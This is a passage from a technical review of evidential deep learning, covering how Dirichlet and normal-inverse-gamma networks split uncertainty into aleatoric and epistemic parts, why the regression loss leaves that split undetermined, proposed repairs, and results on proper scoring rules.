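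They solve this by giving the network target distributions. The target is a sharp Dirichlet distribution centred near the correct class for a familiar input, and the flat one for an OOD input. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the network's output, averaged over both kinds of input. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of objects and animals, the OOD examples came from CIFAR-100, which contains other kinds. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a simple generative model produced them.

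The targets also fix the ratio in advance. Malinin and Gales set α₀ for familiar inputs to 1,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, so the target ratios are 0.001 and 0.01. For OOD inputs, the target ratio is 0.1 on both datasets. If training succeeds, the ratio indicates which of the two groups an input resembles. Its value on familiar inputs reflects the chosen α₀, not the number of similar training examples.

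Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, object that practitioners rarely have OOD examples and that no finite set can represent every kind of unfamiliar input. A Prior Network can output arbitrarily large counts on inputs that resemble neither the in-distribution nor the OOD training data. When they trained one on MNIST with random noise as the OOD data, it did not assign high uncertainty everywhere away from the digits.

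### Counts from an estimated density

Charpentier and colleagues propose to derive the pseudo-counts from how common an input's features are in the training data. An encoder network first reduces the input to a short list of features z. For each class, a normalizing flow (a network that represents a probability density) then estimates the density of these features, p(z|k). If N_k is the number of training examples in class k, then

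α_k = 1 + N_k · p(z|k)

Suppose each of ten classes has 5,000 training examples, and the density at some input is 0.02 for one class, 0.0004 for another and nearly zero for the rest. The pseudo-counts for the first two classes are then 100 and 2. Adding one for each of the ten classes gives an α₀ of 112 and a ratio of about 0.009. Where all densities approach zero, the Dirichlet distribution becomes flat and the ratio rises to its maximum of 0.1. Because a density must integrate to 1, the pseudo-counts of a class integrate to N_k over the whole feature space. Training can raise them near the data only by lowering them elsewhere, so the method needs no OOD examples.

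Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, simplify this to a single density for all classes, which sets the total evidence, while a separate output sets the mean. The same design works for regression, where the evidence determines both ν and 2α. They also prove that under mild conditions the evidence goes to zero as an input is scaled up without bound. This limit doesn't guarantee low evidence for an unfamiliar photograph, because its pixel values are in the same range as a familiar one's and the encoder may still map it to features that are common in the training data.

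These pseudo-counts are more closely connected to the data than those of the other two families, but they are not counts of similar examples, because density depends on the scale of the feature space. Stretching six feature dimensions by a factor of two divides every density, and therefore the evidence, by 64, even though the inputs' relative positions stay the same. In the later method, the total evidence is a setting, which the researchers increased with the number of feature dimensions because this worked better.

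All three families assume that a Dirichlet distribution can describe the belief. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) considers this too restrictive for ambiguous inputs and uses a mixture of Dirichlet distributions instead. Suppose a belief gives equal weight to Dirichlet(19,1) and Dirichlet(1,19). Its mean is 0.5 and each component has an α₀ of 20, the same values as for Dirichlet(10,10). But the components' means are far apart, so the variance ratio E/A is 4.5 instead of 0.05. The rule E/A = 1/α₀ therefore holds for a single Dirichlet distribution but fails for this mixture.

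### Objections to the entropy measures

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept that the entropy identity holds mathematically but question whether its terms measure what researchers take them to measure. They list properties that a suitable measure should have, including that E should be largest when every distribution over the outcomes is equally plausible, grow when a belief spreads out around the same mean, and stay the same when a belief moves without changing its spread.

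Mutual information lacks the first of these properties. For the flat belief about a coin, E is 0.28 bits and A is 0.72, although the observer knows nothing about the coin. E reaches its maximum of 1 bit for an observer who knows more: that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with both equally likely. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

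Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of E. If E is the expected benefit of learning θ before predicting, as in the loss-based definition that Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier later used, the trick coin should have the highest value. Learning θ would remove all doubt about the next toss, whereas with an unknown ordinary coin it would leave 0.72 bits on average. (All three of them were also among the critics.)

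No measure can satisfy both this property and the one about spreading. Moving each θ to 1 with probability θ, and to 0 otherwise, spreads the flat belief into the trick-coin belief without changing the mean. If spreading must always increase E, the trick coin must score higher than the flat belief. Epistemic variance is also higher for the trick coin, at 0.25 compared with 0.083 for the flat belief.

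Mutual information satisfies the spreading property when the mean is fixed. Entropy is concave, so spreading a belief around the same mean lowers the average entropy and leaves the total entropy unchanged. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it grows. Wimmer and colleagues claim that mutual information violates this property too, but their example compares beliefs with different means, 0.7 and 0.5.

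Their objection about moving a belief is sound, but they overstate the effect. They give E as 0.04 bits for a belief spread evenly over θ from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.08 bits for one from 0.45 to 0.85. Direct integration gives 0.039 and 0.043. The effect is larger near the edge of θ's range, where a belief from 0.6 to 1 has an E of 0.068 bits. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) also criticizes the entropy measures for this.

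Variance does better here, since shifting a belief without changing its shape leaves Var[θ] unchanged. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that variance-based measures have this property and several others, though a maximum at the flat belief is not among them. Yoon and Kim cite such results as a reason to use variance. But the variance ratio still changes when the belief shifts, because the aleatoric term A depends on the belief's location. The ratio is 0.056 for the belief from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.091 for the one from 0.6 to 1.

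Another objection to both versions is that A, the average noise under a belief, is only a guess at the true noise and can be far off when there is little data. For an observer with a flat belief, the true entropy of the coin could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, yet the formula gives 0.72. Wimmer and colleagues argue that total uncertainty and E should both be at their maximum at the start of learning. If both have the same scale and the total is the sum of A and E, A must then be zero, even if the outcome is noisy. They suggest that the difference between the total and such an ideal E is at best a lower bound on the true noise. The Dirichlet formulas instead put most of the uncertainty in A when there is no evidence, which is also why the ratio has a ceiling.

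Wimmer and colleagues tested ensembles of ten networks and a Laplace approximation, which samples weights around a single trained network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they increased the training set from 1 to 100 percent of its full size, A started high and fell in three of four cases, although they had expected it to rise towards its true level. When they reduced the images to 10 percent of their resolution, about three by three pixels for MNIST, accuracy collapsed and A rose, but E mostly stayed very low. On shapes that were not in the training data, the Laplace method assigned almost all of the additional uncertainty to E, while the ensemble divided it between A and E. The results therefore depend on how each method approximates the second-order distribution as well as on the entropy measures.

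An experiment by Malinin and Gales separates the two influences better because it applies different measures to the same network. They added strong noise to MNIST digits and tested whether a Prior Network could distinguish them from characters from other alphabets. Mutual information had an AUROC of only 0.22, so it was usually higher for the familiar digits. Differential entropy, which is highest when the Dirichlet distribution is flat, reached 0.998, but it has no matching aleatoric term, so it cannot be used to form a ratio.

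## Why the regression loss cannot determine the ratio

Cross-entropy depends only on the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, so it cannot determine the total evidence α₀. Similarly, evidential regression cannot determine ν, and therefore cannot determine the ratio E/A, which equals 1/ν. The network outputs four parameters, but its loss uses the likelihood of a t-distribution, which has only three: a centre, a width and a number of degrees of freedom.

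Gurevich and Stuke (2018), in *Gradient conjugate priors and multi-layer neural networks*, pointed out the surplus parameter before Amini and colleagues published their method. Gurevich and Stuke maximised the same likelihood with networks that output an equivalent second-order distribution. They showed that, on Gaussian data, the predictive distribution converges to the true one, but the second-order distribution does not converge to the posterior given by Bayesian updating. They concluded that their method estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

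### The path of equal likelihood

Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, combines β and ν into a single quantity, c = β(1+ν)/ν. With e for the error y−γ, the Ω in the loss becomes 2νc, and the negative log-likelihood is

NLL = ½ log(π/ν) − α log(2νc) + (α+½) log(ν(e²+2c)) + log(Γ(α)/Γ(α+½))

The first three terms contain log ν with the factors −½, −α and α+½, which add up to zero. What remains is

NLL = ½ log(2πc) + (α+½) log(1+e²/(2c)) + log(Γ(α)/Γ(α+½))

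This depends on γ, α and c alone. Every pair of ν and β with the same c therefore fits the data equally well, and these pairs form a path, β = cν/(1+ν). Along it,

A = c/(α−1) · ν/(1+ν) and E = c/(α−1) · 1/(1+ν)

The sum of the two is always c/(α−1), while ν alone controls how they divide it.

The earlier example had γ = 2, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8, so c is 10 and the path is β = 10ν/(1+ν). The last column of the table gives the evidence penalty for an outcome of 5, before it is multiplied by λ.

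| ν | β | A | E | Total | E/A | A/E | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.90 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.01 | 100 | 609 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 4 | 33 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.05 | 4.95 | 5 | 100 | 0.01 | 9.06 |

All four rows describe the same t-distribution, so every outcome has the same NLL whichever row the network outputs.

An outcome differs from γ by the sum of the error in the mean and the noise, and only this sum is observable. Meinert and Lavin compare this to adding two Gaussian variables with different variances, where the distribution of the sum determines the total variance but not the variance of each variable. Meinert and colleagues add that separating the two kinds of uncertainty at a single point requires assuming some smoothness across inputs and knowing something beforehand about at least one of the two kinds.

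The rows of the table imply different correlations between two outcomes that share the same μ and σ². The covariance of such a pair is Var[μ], so its correlation is E/(A+E), which is 0.2 for ν = 4 and 0.99 for ν = 0.01. But the loss scores each training outcome separately, as if each had its own μ and σ², so it does not depend on this correlation. A larger training set does not help, because each additional outcome adds a term that is constant along the path.

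The path exists separately at every input. A sufficiently flexible network could set E/A to 0.01 for half of the inputs and 100 for the other half, then swap the two values, without changing the likelihood of any outcome. The likelihood therefore does not determine how high the ratio is or which inputs have the higher ratio.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove that many second-order distributions lead to the same predictive distribution, for both the normal-inverse-gamma and Dirichlet families. They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples of a two-class problem, varying only the initial weights. When they trained with the likelihood alone, the average pseudo-counts differed widely from run to run. Adding a penalty reduced the variation considerably, as one would expect if the penalty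 selects one of many equally good solutions. This experiment was on classification, but they report that a regression simulation also agreed with the theory.

Even a unique solution would not guarantee a meaningful E. For count data, evidential methods combine a Poisson distribution with a gamma distribution over its rate, and the predictive distribution determines both parameters of the gamma distribution. Jürgens and colleagues still consider the resulting epistemic uncertainty arbitrary. Training finds the gamma distribution that best fits the counts, but its spread need not match how much the estimated rate would vary from one training set to another.

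### What the penalty adds

The evidence penalty, λ|y−γ|(2ν+α), does depend on ν, so it breaks the tie between the points on the path, always in favour of smaller ν unless the prediction is exactly right. Along the path, the NLL, γ and α stay constant, and the only part of the loss that changes is 2λ|y−γ|ν. This term is zero everywhere if the prediction is exactly right. Otherwise it falls linearly as ν falls, and the outcome y affects only how steeply it falls.

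This happens even when the predictions are good. If the outcomes in the example follow the predicted t-distribution exactly, the average absolute error is still about 1.68, so the average penalty before multiplication by λ is 18.4 at ν = 4 and 5.1 at ν = 0.01. Whatever the data, the network can always lower its loss by reducing ν and adjusting β to match. Since ν must be positive, the loss approaches a limit as ν goes to 0 but has no minimum along the path.

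Meinert and Lavin conclude that this drives A/E to zero and makes both values useless. At the limit, E would account for all of the uncertainty at every input, even those with thousands of similar training examples and a lot of noise. They add that the limit is numerically unstable and that optimisers fail to reach it in practice.

Changing the penalty's settings does not remove the problem. Using their preferred count of total evidence, ν+2α, halves the slope along the path but does not change the limit. Reducing λ also makes the slope smaller, and setting it to 0 brings back the tie.

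Meinert and colleagues make the broader objection that a loss that training can minimise independently of the data carries no information about the four parameters. That claim is too strong for γ, α and c, which still have to fit the outcomes, so the predictive distribution can be good even if the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is arbitrary.

The penalty contains only the error and the evidence that the network itself outputs. To justify using it as a prior, as Bayesian statisticians do to settle what the data leave open, it would also need to contain relevant knowledge, such as how many training examples resemble the input. Wang accordingly distinguishes selecting a point on the path from identifying it. A penalty can favour one point, but it adds no observation of the missing quantity. An independent measurement of A would provide that observation. If the total variance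 is 5 and repeated measurements show that A is 4, then E is 1 and ν must be 4.

Some recent papers acknowledge the ambiguity. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), on uncertainty in particle physics calculations, notes that the likelihood alone leaves the four outputs underdetermined. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) calls the division between the two terms unidentifiable and sensitive to the design of the loss. The review *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) says that, depending on the loss and the penalty, the learned E may not vanish even with infinite data. The path offers one explanation for this. Noise keeps |y−γ| above zero on average however large the training set is, so the incentive to lower ν persists.

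The original loss is still used. *EviDep* (2026), a method for estimating depression scores from several types of data, trains with the same likelihood and penalty, including the penalty's factor 2ν+α.

### Two opposite limits

The limits ν → 0 and ν → ∞ are easy to confuse because A/E goes to zero in the first and E/A goes to zero in the second, and papers differ in which ratio they report.

As ν goes to 0 along the path, the evidence for the mean vanishes. In the example, β and A go to 0 and E goes to 5, so A/E goes to 0. At ν = 0.01, the average noise variance is only 0.05. The second-order distribution then describes outcomes with hardly any noise around a mean that could lie almost anywhere in the predictive distribution.

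As ν goes to infinity, β goes to 10, A to 5 and E to 0, so E/A goes to 0 and A/E diverges. In this limit, the second-order distribution describes a mean that is exactly 2, with noise of unknown variance around it.

Neither limit is wrong in itself. In Bayesian updating, a ν near 0 is appropriate before any observations, and a very large ν is appropriate after very many. The fault in the regression loss is that it favours a small ν at every input, regardless of the number of observations. (E can also vanish in classifiers and ensembles, but from causes unrelated to this path.)

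Suppose an engineer uses E to decide where to collect more data. If ν is far too small, noisy inputs look as if more data would help, and the engineer spends money on measurements that barely reduce the uncertainty. A ν that is far too large makes E small even where there is almost no training data, so the engineer collects no data where they are most needed.

Large values of ν on the path also conflict with the interpretation of the parameters as counts. At ν = 100 and α = 3, the parameters correspond to 100 imagined measurements of the mean but only 6 of the variance. Real observations would add equally to both counts. Meinert and Lavin therefore consider it unnatural for the two counts to differ greatly in scale, or for their ratio to fluctuate strongly across a dataset, but the likelihood does not prevent either.

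### Estimating α from the tails

Unlike ν, α affects the predictive distribution, so enough data can determine it in principle. It sets the degrees of freedom, 2α, which mainly control how heavy the tails are. Most outcomes fall near the centre, where a change in α looks much like a change in width.

In the example, the t-distribution has 6 degrees of freedom and a squared scale of 3.33. Another t-distribution, with 20 degrees of freedom (α = 10) and a squared scale of 3.64, has the same centre and also puts half of its outcomes within 1.31 units of it. The densities at the centre differ by less than 2 percent. The distributions differ mainly in the tails, where the first puts 1 percent of outcomes more than 6.8 units from the centre and the second puts about 0.2 percent. Among 100 outcomes, we would expect an average of one that far out under the first distribution and about 0.2 under the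 second, so we can hardly tell the two apart from a sample of that size.

This uncertainty also affects A and E, because both formulas divide by α−1. The total variance is 5 for the first distribution and 4.04 for the second. The ratio is still 1/ν, so errors in α would affect it only if a method derived ν from α.

Meinert and Lavin tested how well a fit recovers these parameters when the model is correct. They drew samples from t-distributions with known parameters and ran 200 fits for each sample size. The estimates of both the degrees of freedom and the width were biased in small samples, and the bias shrank as the samples grew. The two errors are linked because a wrong width can partly compensate for a wrong number of degrees of freedom.

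This task is harder for a neural network, because it fits a separate t-distribution at every input. Only the shared weights link these fits, so it is hard to say how many outcomes effectively contribute to each estimate of α. Meinert and Lavin also point out that real data often depart from a Gaussian in the tails, which affect the estimate most.

Even a precise estimate of α may not correspond to a number of measurements of the variance. A t-distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, so its heavy tails can reflect noise whose variance differs from one outcome to the next. Gurevich and Stuke show that with purely Gaussian data, α grows without bound during training, because the best-fitting t-distribution is then a Gaussian. A small percentage of outliers in the training data is enough to keep α finite. The fit then overestimates the variance of the ordinary data, and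 they derive a formula to correct it. In their setting, a small α is a sign of contaminated data, whereas under the evidential interpretation it would be a sign that the network has seen too little data.

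## What trained regression networks measure, and proposed repairs

The evidence penalty pushes ν down at every input, so in theory E should eventually exceed A everywhere. Yet trained networks often produce a low E near the training data and a high E far from it. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues tracked the four outputs during training.

### Learning speed as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty

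They averaged their 50 runs on the cubic problem, where the noise has a standard deviation of 3. In each run, they trained a small network on 1,000 examples for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) with λ = 0.01.

The network learned some parts of the curve faster than others, which affected ν through the penalty. The derivative of the penalty with respect to ν is 2λ|y−γ|, so a larger error lowers ν faster. At an input of 4, an untrained network that predicts values near 0 is off by about 64, which gives a derivative of 1.28. Once the network has learned the curve, only the noise remains, so the average error falls to about 2.4 and the derivative to 0.05. Meinert and colleagues found that the errors in the first few epochs largely determine how small ν eventually becomes.

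The final ν therefore depends mainly on how quickly the network learned the region around an input. Learning speed depends partly on the amount of data, because a region with few examples contributes little to the loss, but it also depends on the shape of the curve. On the cubic problem, the early errors are largest at the ends of the training range. A network that continues this trend beyond the range will output a high E where there are no training data. By the same reasoning, a part of the curve that is hard to learn should get a high E even if many examples cover it.

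The experiment also explains why ν does not fall straight to 0. The width of the t-distribution, w = √(β(1+ν)/(να)), also depends on ν. Early in training, the errors are much larger than w, so widening the distribution raises the likelihood, and lowering ν both widens it and reduces the penalty. As γ approaches the curve, w becomes too large for the remaining errors. Narrowing the distribution now raises the likelihood, which works against the penalty and holds ν roughly where it is. The network reaches the path of equal likelihood, where ν can fall without making the fit worse, only when w has shrunk to about 3. By then the errors are small and the penalty's gradient is weak. The path is also curved, which keeps the optimiser from building up momentum.

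When Meinert and colleagues added a similar penalty to a likelihood that did not contain ν, optimisers quickly drove ν to 0 within machine precision, even for very small λ. The surplus parameter that makes the split ambiguous therefore also slows this collapse.

The pattern of E looked plausible, but the magnitudes were wrong. The reported aleatoric value, √A, peaked at about 0.7 instead of 3. The width w was close to 3, and α settled near 2 within the training range. These figures imply that ν was about 0.03 and E about 36 times A at the peak. With 1,000 examples of one smooth curve, nearly all of the uncertainty should have been noise.

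### Different measures from the same outputs

Because w was correct, Meinert and colleagues propose it as the aleatoric measure. For the epistemic measure they propose 1/√ν, the ratio of the two standard deviations under the original formulas. With the earlier values of ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8, w is 1.83 and 1/√ν is 0.5.

The advantage of w is that the data determine it. Its square equals c/α, where c is the combination of β and ν that appears in the likelihood, so w is the same at every point on the path. But w measures the whole spread of outcomes around the prediction, including errors that more data would remove. The other measure, 1/√ν, still depends on the penalty. It also has no units, so we cannot add its square to w² to get a total variance.

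w is a slightly biased estimate of the noise. If α stays at 2, the t-distribution that best fits Gaussian noise has a width about 17 percent below the noise's standard deviation. Meinert and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by replacing the t-distribution with a Gaussian of variance β/ν, which removes α. The average predictions were similar, but predictions varied much more between initialisations. For most applications, Meinert and colleagues prefer the biased but more stable version.

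They then returned to the depth-estimation task, using the original scripts and changing only the uncertainty measure. The original epistemic score, √E, gave nearly the same results as w, both when they discarded the most uncertain pixels and in the calibration curves. The redefined measure, 1/√ν, was less helpful. The formulas show how √E and w can agree so closely:

E/w² = α/((α−1)(1+ν))

If ν is well below 1 and α varies little between pixels, this quotient is almost constant, so E ranks the pixels by the total width of the forecast.

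Meinert and colleagues suggest that the width w helps find unfamiliar inputs because it becomes much too large where the network fits poorly, and this excess outweighs the noise if the noise is small. To check, they trained an ordinary, non-evidential network with a Gaussian likelihood and used its predicted standard deviation as the epistemic score. After 26,000 training steps, this score was well calibrated. After 45,000 steps, it was less well calibrated but better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. They expect that a similar shift explains the evidential network's good results on this task, though they call their account of such a complex dataset speculative.

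They call the method a heuristic because its epistemic values are neither Bayesian nor frequentist uncertainties, and only relative differences between inputs are meaningful. They also concede that their changes do not solve the underlying problem. But the exact size of these values matters less if high values are only used to refer cases to a human, and they still consider the method useful because it needs no unfamiliar examples for training.

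### Changing the penalty

To keep noise from inflating the penalty, Meinert and colleagues divide the error by w:

Penalty = λ|(y−γ)/w|(2ν+α)

This made no significant difference on the cubic problem, as expected, because the noise in that problem is constant. It also doesn't remove the incentive to lower ν, since w does not change along the path.

They designed another problem with uneven noise. The target is 0 except for a pulse of height 1 and width 0.005, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 to the left of the pulse's centre and 0.1 to the right. The network fits the pulse badly, so E should be high there and about equal on both sides. With the original loss, the epistemic measure was lopsided because it included some of the noise. With the modified loss, it was symmetric apart from variation between runs. However, the modified loss also used the Gaussian likelihood instead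 of the t-distribution, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from dividing by the width.

Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024), in *DeepUQ*, tested w as a noise estimate in networks trained with the t-distribution and the normalised penalty. They ran 12 experiments on points along straight lines and on simulated galaxy images, adding noise of three known strengths to either the inputs or the outputs. The predicted noise always increased with the true noise, but only two of the 12 evidential networks were calibrated, compared with seven of the ensembles. Most evidential networks overestimated weak noise and underestimated stronger noise.

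Nevin and colleagues counted a network as calibrated if its average noise estimate across the test set was within one standard deviation of the true noise, using the standard deviation of those same estimates. This criterion is stricter for a network whose estimates vary little. Even though all the data were simple and the noise had constant strength, w was only a rough guide to the size of the noise.

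Another repair replaces the factor 2ν+α. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) multiplies the absolute error by a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's normal-inverse-gamma distribution and a reference distribution. The reference has the same γ and ν, but its α is 1 and its β is a task-dependent constant, β_r, so the divergence depends only on the network's α and β.

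This changes what happens along the path. At a fixed α, the divergence is smallest at β = αβ_r, so the penalty no longer favours ever smaller values of ν. In the earlier example, c is 10 and α is 3. With β_r = 1, the preferred point has β = 3, A = 1.5 and E = 3.5. With β_r = 3, it has β = 9, A = 4.5 and E = 0.5. (If β_r exceeds c/α, here 3.33, the penalty pushes ν towards infinity instead.)

The constant β_r thus determines A, and E is the rest of the total variance. If the noise doubles the total from 5 to 10 at the same α, the preferred A remains 4.5 and E rises from 0.5 to 5.5. Setting A this way is reasonable if β_r comes from a known measurement error that is the same for every input; otherwise, the practitioner is again choosing the split.

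*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* addresses a different fault. When α is close to 1, the softplus function that produces it is almost flat, so changing the network's raw output hardly changes α and the training signal for α vanishes. A network that starts in this region, where the predicted variance is huge, cannot get out of it. The proposed remedy is to add the term

−λ₁|y−γ| log(e^(α−1) − 1)

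to the loss, where λ₁ is another constant. The logarithm equals the raw output itself, so the signal no longer vanishes and is proportional to the error. It pushes α up, whereas the original penalty pushes α down.

On the depth images, the new term reduced the calibration error from 0.226 to 0.024 when training deliberately started in the problematic region, and from 0.137 to 0.029 under normal conditions. The second comparison may overstate the improvement, because Amini and colleagues had reported an error of 0.033 for the original loss on this dataset, though with a different training/test split. Calibration error concerns the total width of the predictive distribution. The new term does not resolve the ambiguity between ν and β, because it stays constant along the path, where α does not change.

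### Tying ν to the tails

Meinert and Lavin had earlier proposed to accept that the likelihood determines only three parameters and to remove the fourth. They set

2α = rν

where r is a constant that the practitioner chooses for the whole dataset. No penalty is then necessary, because each t-distribution corresponds to exactly one set of parameters. The constraint also has a sensible limit. As ν grows and E vanishes, α grows too, and the t-distribution becomes a Gaussian.

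The ratio E/A is now r/(2α), so the data determine how it varies between inputs, but r sets its overall level. The table shows this for the running example, with α = 3 and c = 10. All four rows describe the same t-distribution, so they fit the data equally well.

| r | ν | A | E | E/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 4.92 | 0.08 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 6 | 4.29 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
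| 10 | 0.6 | 1.88 | 3.13 | 1.67 |

Meinert and Lavin acknowledge this loss of the global scale and advise rescaling the uncertainties afterwards if their absolute size matters. Bayesian updating suggests r = 1, because each real observation adds 1 to both ν and 2α. But α must exceed 1, so setting r = 1 keeps E/A below 0.5, and E is always less than a third of the total variance.

The ratio also depends on α, which is difficult to estimate from the tails. Gurevich and Stuke showed that α grows without bound on purely Gaussian data, which would send this ratio to 0. If the noise has heavy tails, α stays small and the ratio stays high, even with unlimited data.

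*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* compares the coupling at r = 1 with the original penalty at λ = 0.01. Its networks predict amplitudes, from which physicists calculate the probability of a given outcome of a particle collision. On clean simulated data, both versions had an average relative error of about 0.003 percent, and A matched the size of the errors well. E was much smaller than A and underestimated the errors, slightly more with the coupling.

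These clean amplitudes contain no noise, so A should have been zero by the definition used here. According to the study, A can absorb errors caused by a network's limited flexibility, which a better network would reduce. The result is the opposite of the cubic experiment, where E far exceeded A under the same penalty. A likely reason is that the pressure on ν is proportional to the error, and the errors here are tiny.

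The two versions differed more when the researchers added noise only to collisions in a narrow energy range. The coupled network recovered the noisy region at relative noise levels of 1 and 10 percent, but it blurred the edges at 0.1 percent. For narrower regions, it located the boundaries but misjudged the amount of noise. The study reports, without giving figures, that the version with the penalty did significantly worse. An ensemble reproduced the noise more accurately than the coupled network, including when the noise rose to a sharp peak.

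*ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, describes a related design. The network outputs a number of observations n, their mean and spread, and the usual Bayesian update turns these into the four parameters. Both ν and 2α then increase by n from fixed starting values, which ties them together much as r = 1 does. But the network still outputs n, and nothing makes it equal to the number of similar training examples. *ELECTRIC* uses the term "operational evidential quantities" for parameters that a network predicts directly, and says they should be judged by calibration, correlation with errors and reconstruction quality.

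### The response to more data

If ν acted as a count, it would grow with the training set, and E would shrink. Meinert and Lavin tested this on the coupled version, using 300 points scattered around a circle, dense on one side and increasingly sparse towards the other. They trained 100 networks with r = 1 and restricted the degrees of freedom to between 3 and 13. On average, the degrees of freedom dropped where the points were sparse, so E/A rose there as it should, but some networks did not show this pattern. Training on more points raised the degrees of freedom everywhere, while training on fewer led the networks to overfit.

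They attribute this to the flexibility of the t-distribution, which fits a few scattered points more easily than a Gaussian. This advantage disappears as the points become dense. The ratio therefore moved in the right direction but did not track the number of examples. With an upper limit of 13 degrees of freedom, E/A cannot fall below 1/13, however many examples there are.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, compared E for the original loss with a direct measurement. They simulated a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where noise is low, and is smooth on the right, where noise is high. Because the data were simulated, they could draw 20 separate training sets and train 10 networks on each. The variance of the predictions across these 200 networks shows how much a prediction depends on the training set and random initialisation. The table gives averages over the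 test inputs.

| Training examples | Variance across the 200 networks | E from the evidential network | E from an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.004 |

When the data grew from 100 to 500 examples, the measured variance fell by about two-thirds, but the evidential network's average E rose, the only increase among the eight methods tested. Its average over five runs matches the measured variance at 500 examples, but this looks like a coincidence because the two moved in opposite directions. The standard deviation at 500 examples was 0.007, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but there is no sign of the expected fall.

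A did not improve either. Its average distance from the true noise grew from 0.75 to 0.97, although the predictions became more accurate. The ensemble's distance fell from 0.24 to 0.12. Jiménez and colleagues used the original loss with λ = 0.01 on a single simulated curve, so their experiment does not show how the coupled version would respond to more data.

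## How the epistemic term vanishes or is set by the penalty

The regression loss leaves ν undetermined because it averages over the second-order distribution first and then scores the resulting forecast. Many evidential classifiers instead score every plausible first-order distribution against the observed label and then average the scores. Jürgens and colleagues call these two methods inner and outer loss minimisation, respectively. Outer loss minimisation determines the spread of the second-order distribution, but the amount of data doesn't affect that spread. E goes to zero unless there is a penalty, in which case the penalty's weight determines its size.

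### Why a single point has the lowest loss

Suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, and a model represents its uncertainty about the probability of heads, θ, with a beta distribution. The log loss is −ln θ for each head and −ln(1−θ) for each tail. The outer version averages this loss over the beta distribution, and then over the ten tosses.

| Belief about θ | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), the flat belief | 1.000 |
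| Beta(8, 4) | 0.655 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 0.616 |
| Certain that θ = 0.7 | 0.611 |

Bayesian updating from a flat belief gives Beta(8, 4), which is still quite wide, as it should be after ten tosses. But the loss keeps falling as the belief narrows around 0.7, and is lowest when the belief is completely certain. The loss values would be the same for 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, because the average depends only on the proportion of heads.

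This follows from Jensen's inequality. Log loss is convex in θ, so its average over a belief about θ is never lower than its value at the belief's mean. Concentrating the belief at its mean therefore never raises the average loss. Squared error is also convex, and the part of Sensoy and colleagues' fit term that shrinks as α₀ grows is exactly the extra loss from spreading the belief.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved this formally, using two minimal requirements for a loss: E should fall, on average, as the sample grows, and the belief should converge to the true θ with unlimited data. An averaged convex loss fails the first requirement because E is zero at every sample size. Strictly speaking, no beta or Dirichlet distribution attains the minimum, so the pseudo-counts keep growing.

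Jürgens and colleagues extended the result to networks with input features, and to regression and count data. If the network is flexible enough, certainty at every training input minimises the loss. In their experiment with 40 differently initialised networks, the average pseudo-counts under the outer loss without a penalty were still rising after 15,000 epochs.

### Scoring a belief against labels

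A different loss might avoid this problem. Suitable losses, called strictly proper scoring rules, exist for ordinary predictions. Under such a rule, a forecaster minimizes their expected loss only by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes that heads has a probability of 0.7 expects a log loss of 0.61 if they report 0.7 and 0.76 if they report 0.9.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss gives the same incentive for second-order distributions. Such a loss would have to score a reported belief against a single observed outcome and give the honest report the best score.

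No loss of this kind can be strictly proper. The observer with a flat belief about the coin and the one who is certain that it is fair both expect heads half of the time, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. Whatever report is best for one is therefore also best for the other. Under a strictly proper loss, each observer's only best report would be the honest one, but their honest reports differ.

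Two tosses of the same coin would distinguish these observers, because the probability of two heads is 1/3 under the flat belief and 1/4 for the fair coin. But the loss scores each outcome separately, as in regression.

In their 2023 paper, Bengs and colleagues aim for a stronger result, that no loss lets honest reporting even tie for best. They prove this under either of two sets of conditions but concede that these do not cover every case. They conclude only that there "seems to be no" loss with the right incentive.

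One part of the theorem does not hold as stated. With two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction meets the first set of conditions, yet an honest report minimises it. The practical conclusion still holds, because every other report with the same mean also minimises this loss, which therefore gives no reason to report the right spread.

The second set of conditions covers the original evidential regression loss. An observer who knows the mean of a noisy outcome exactly would have to report an infinite ν. The penalty λ|y−γ|(2ν+α) would then be infinite unless the outcome equaled the mean, so the observer would get a lower loss by reporting a finite ν, which overstates the epistemic uncertainty.

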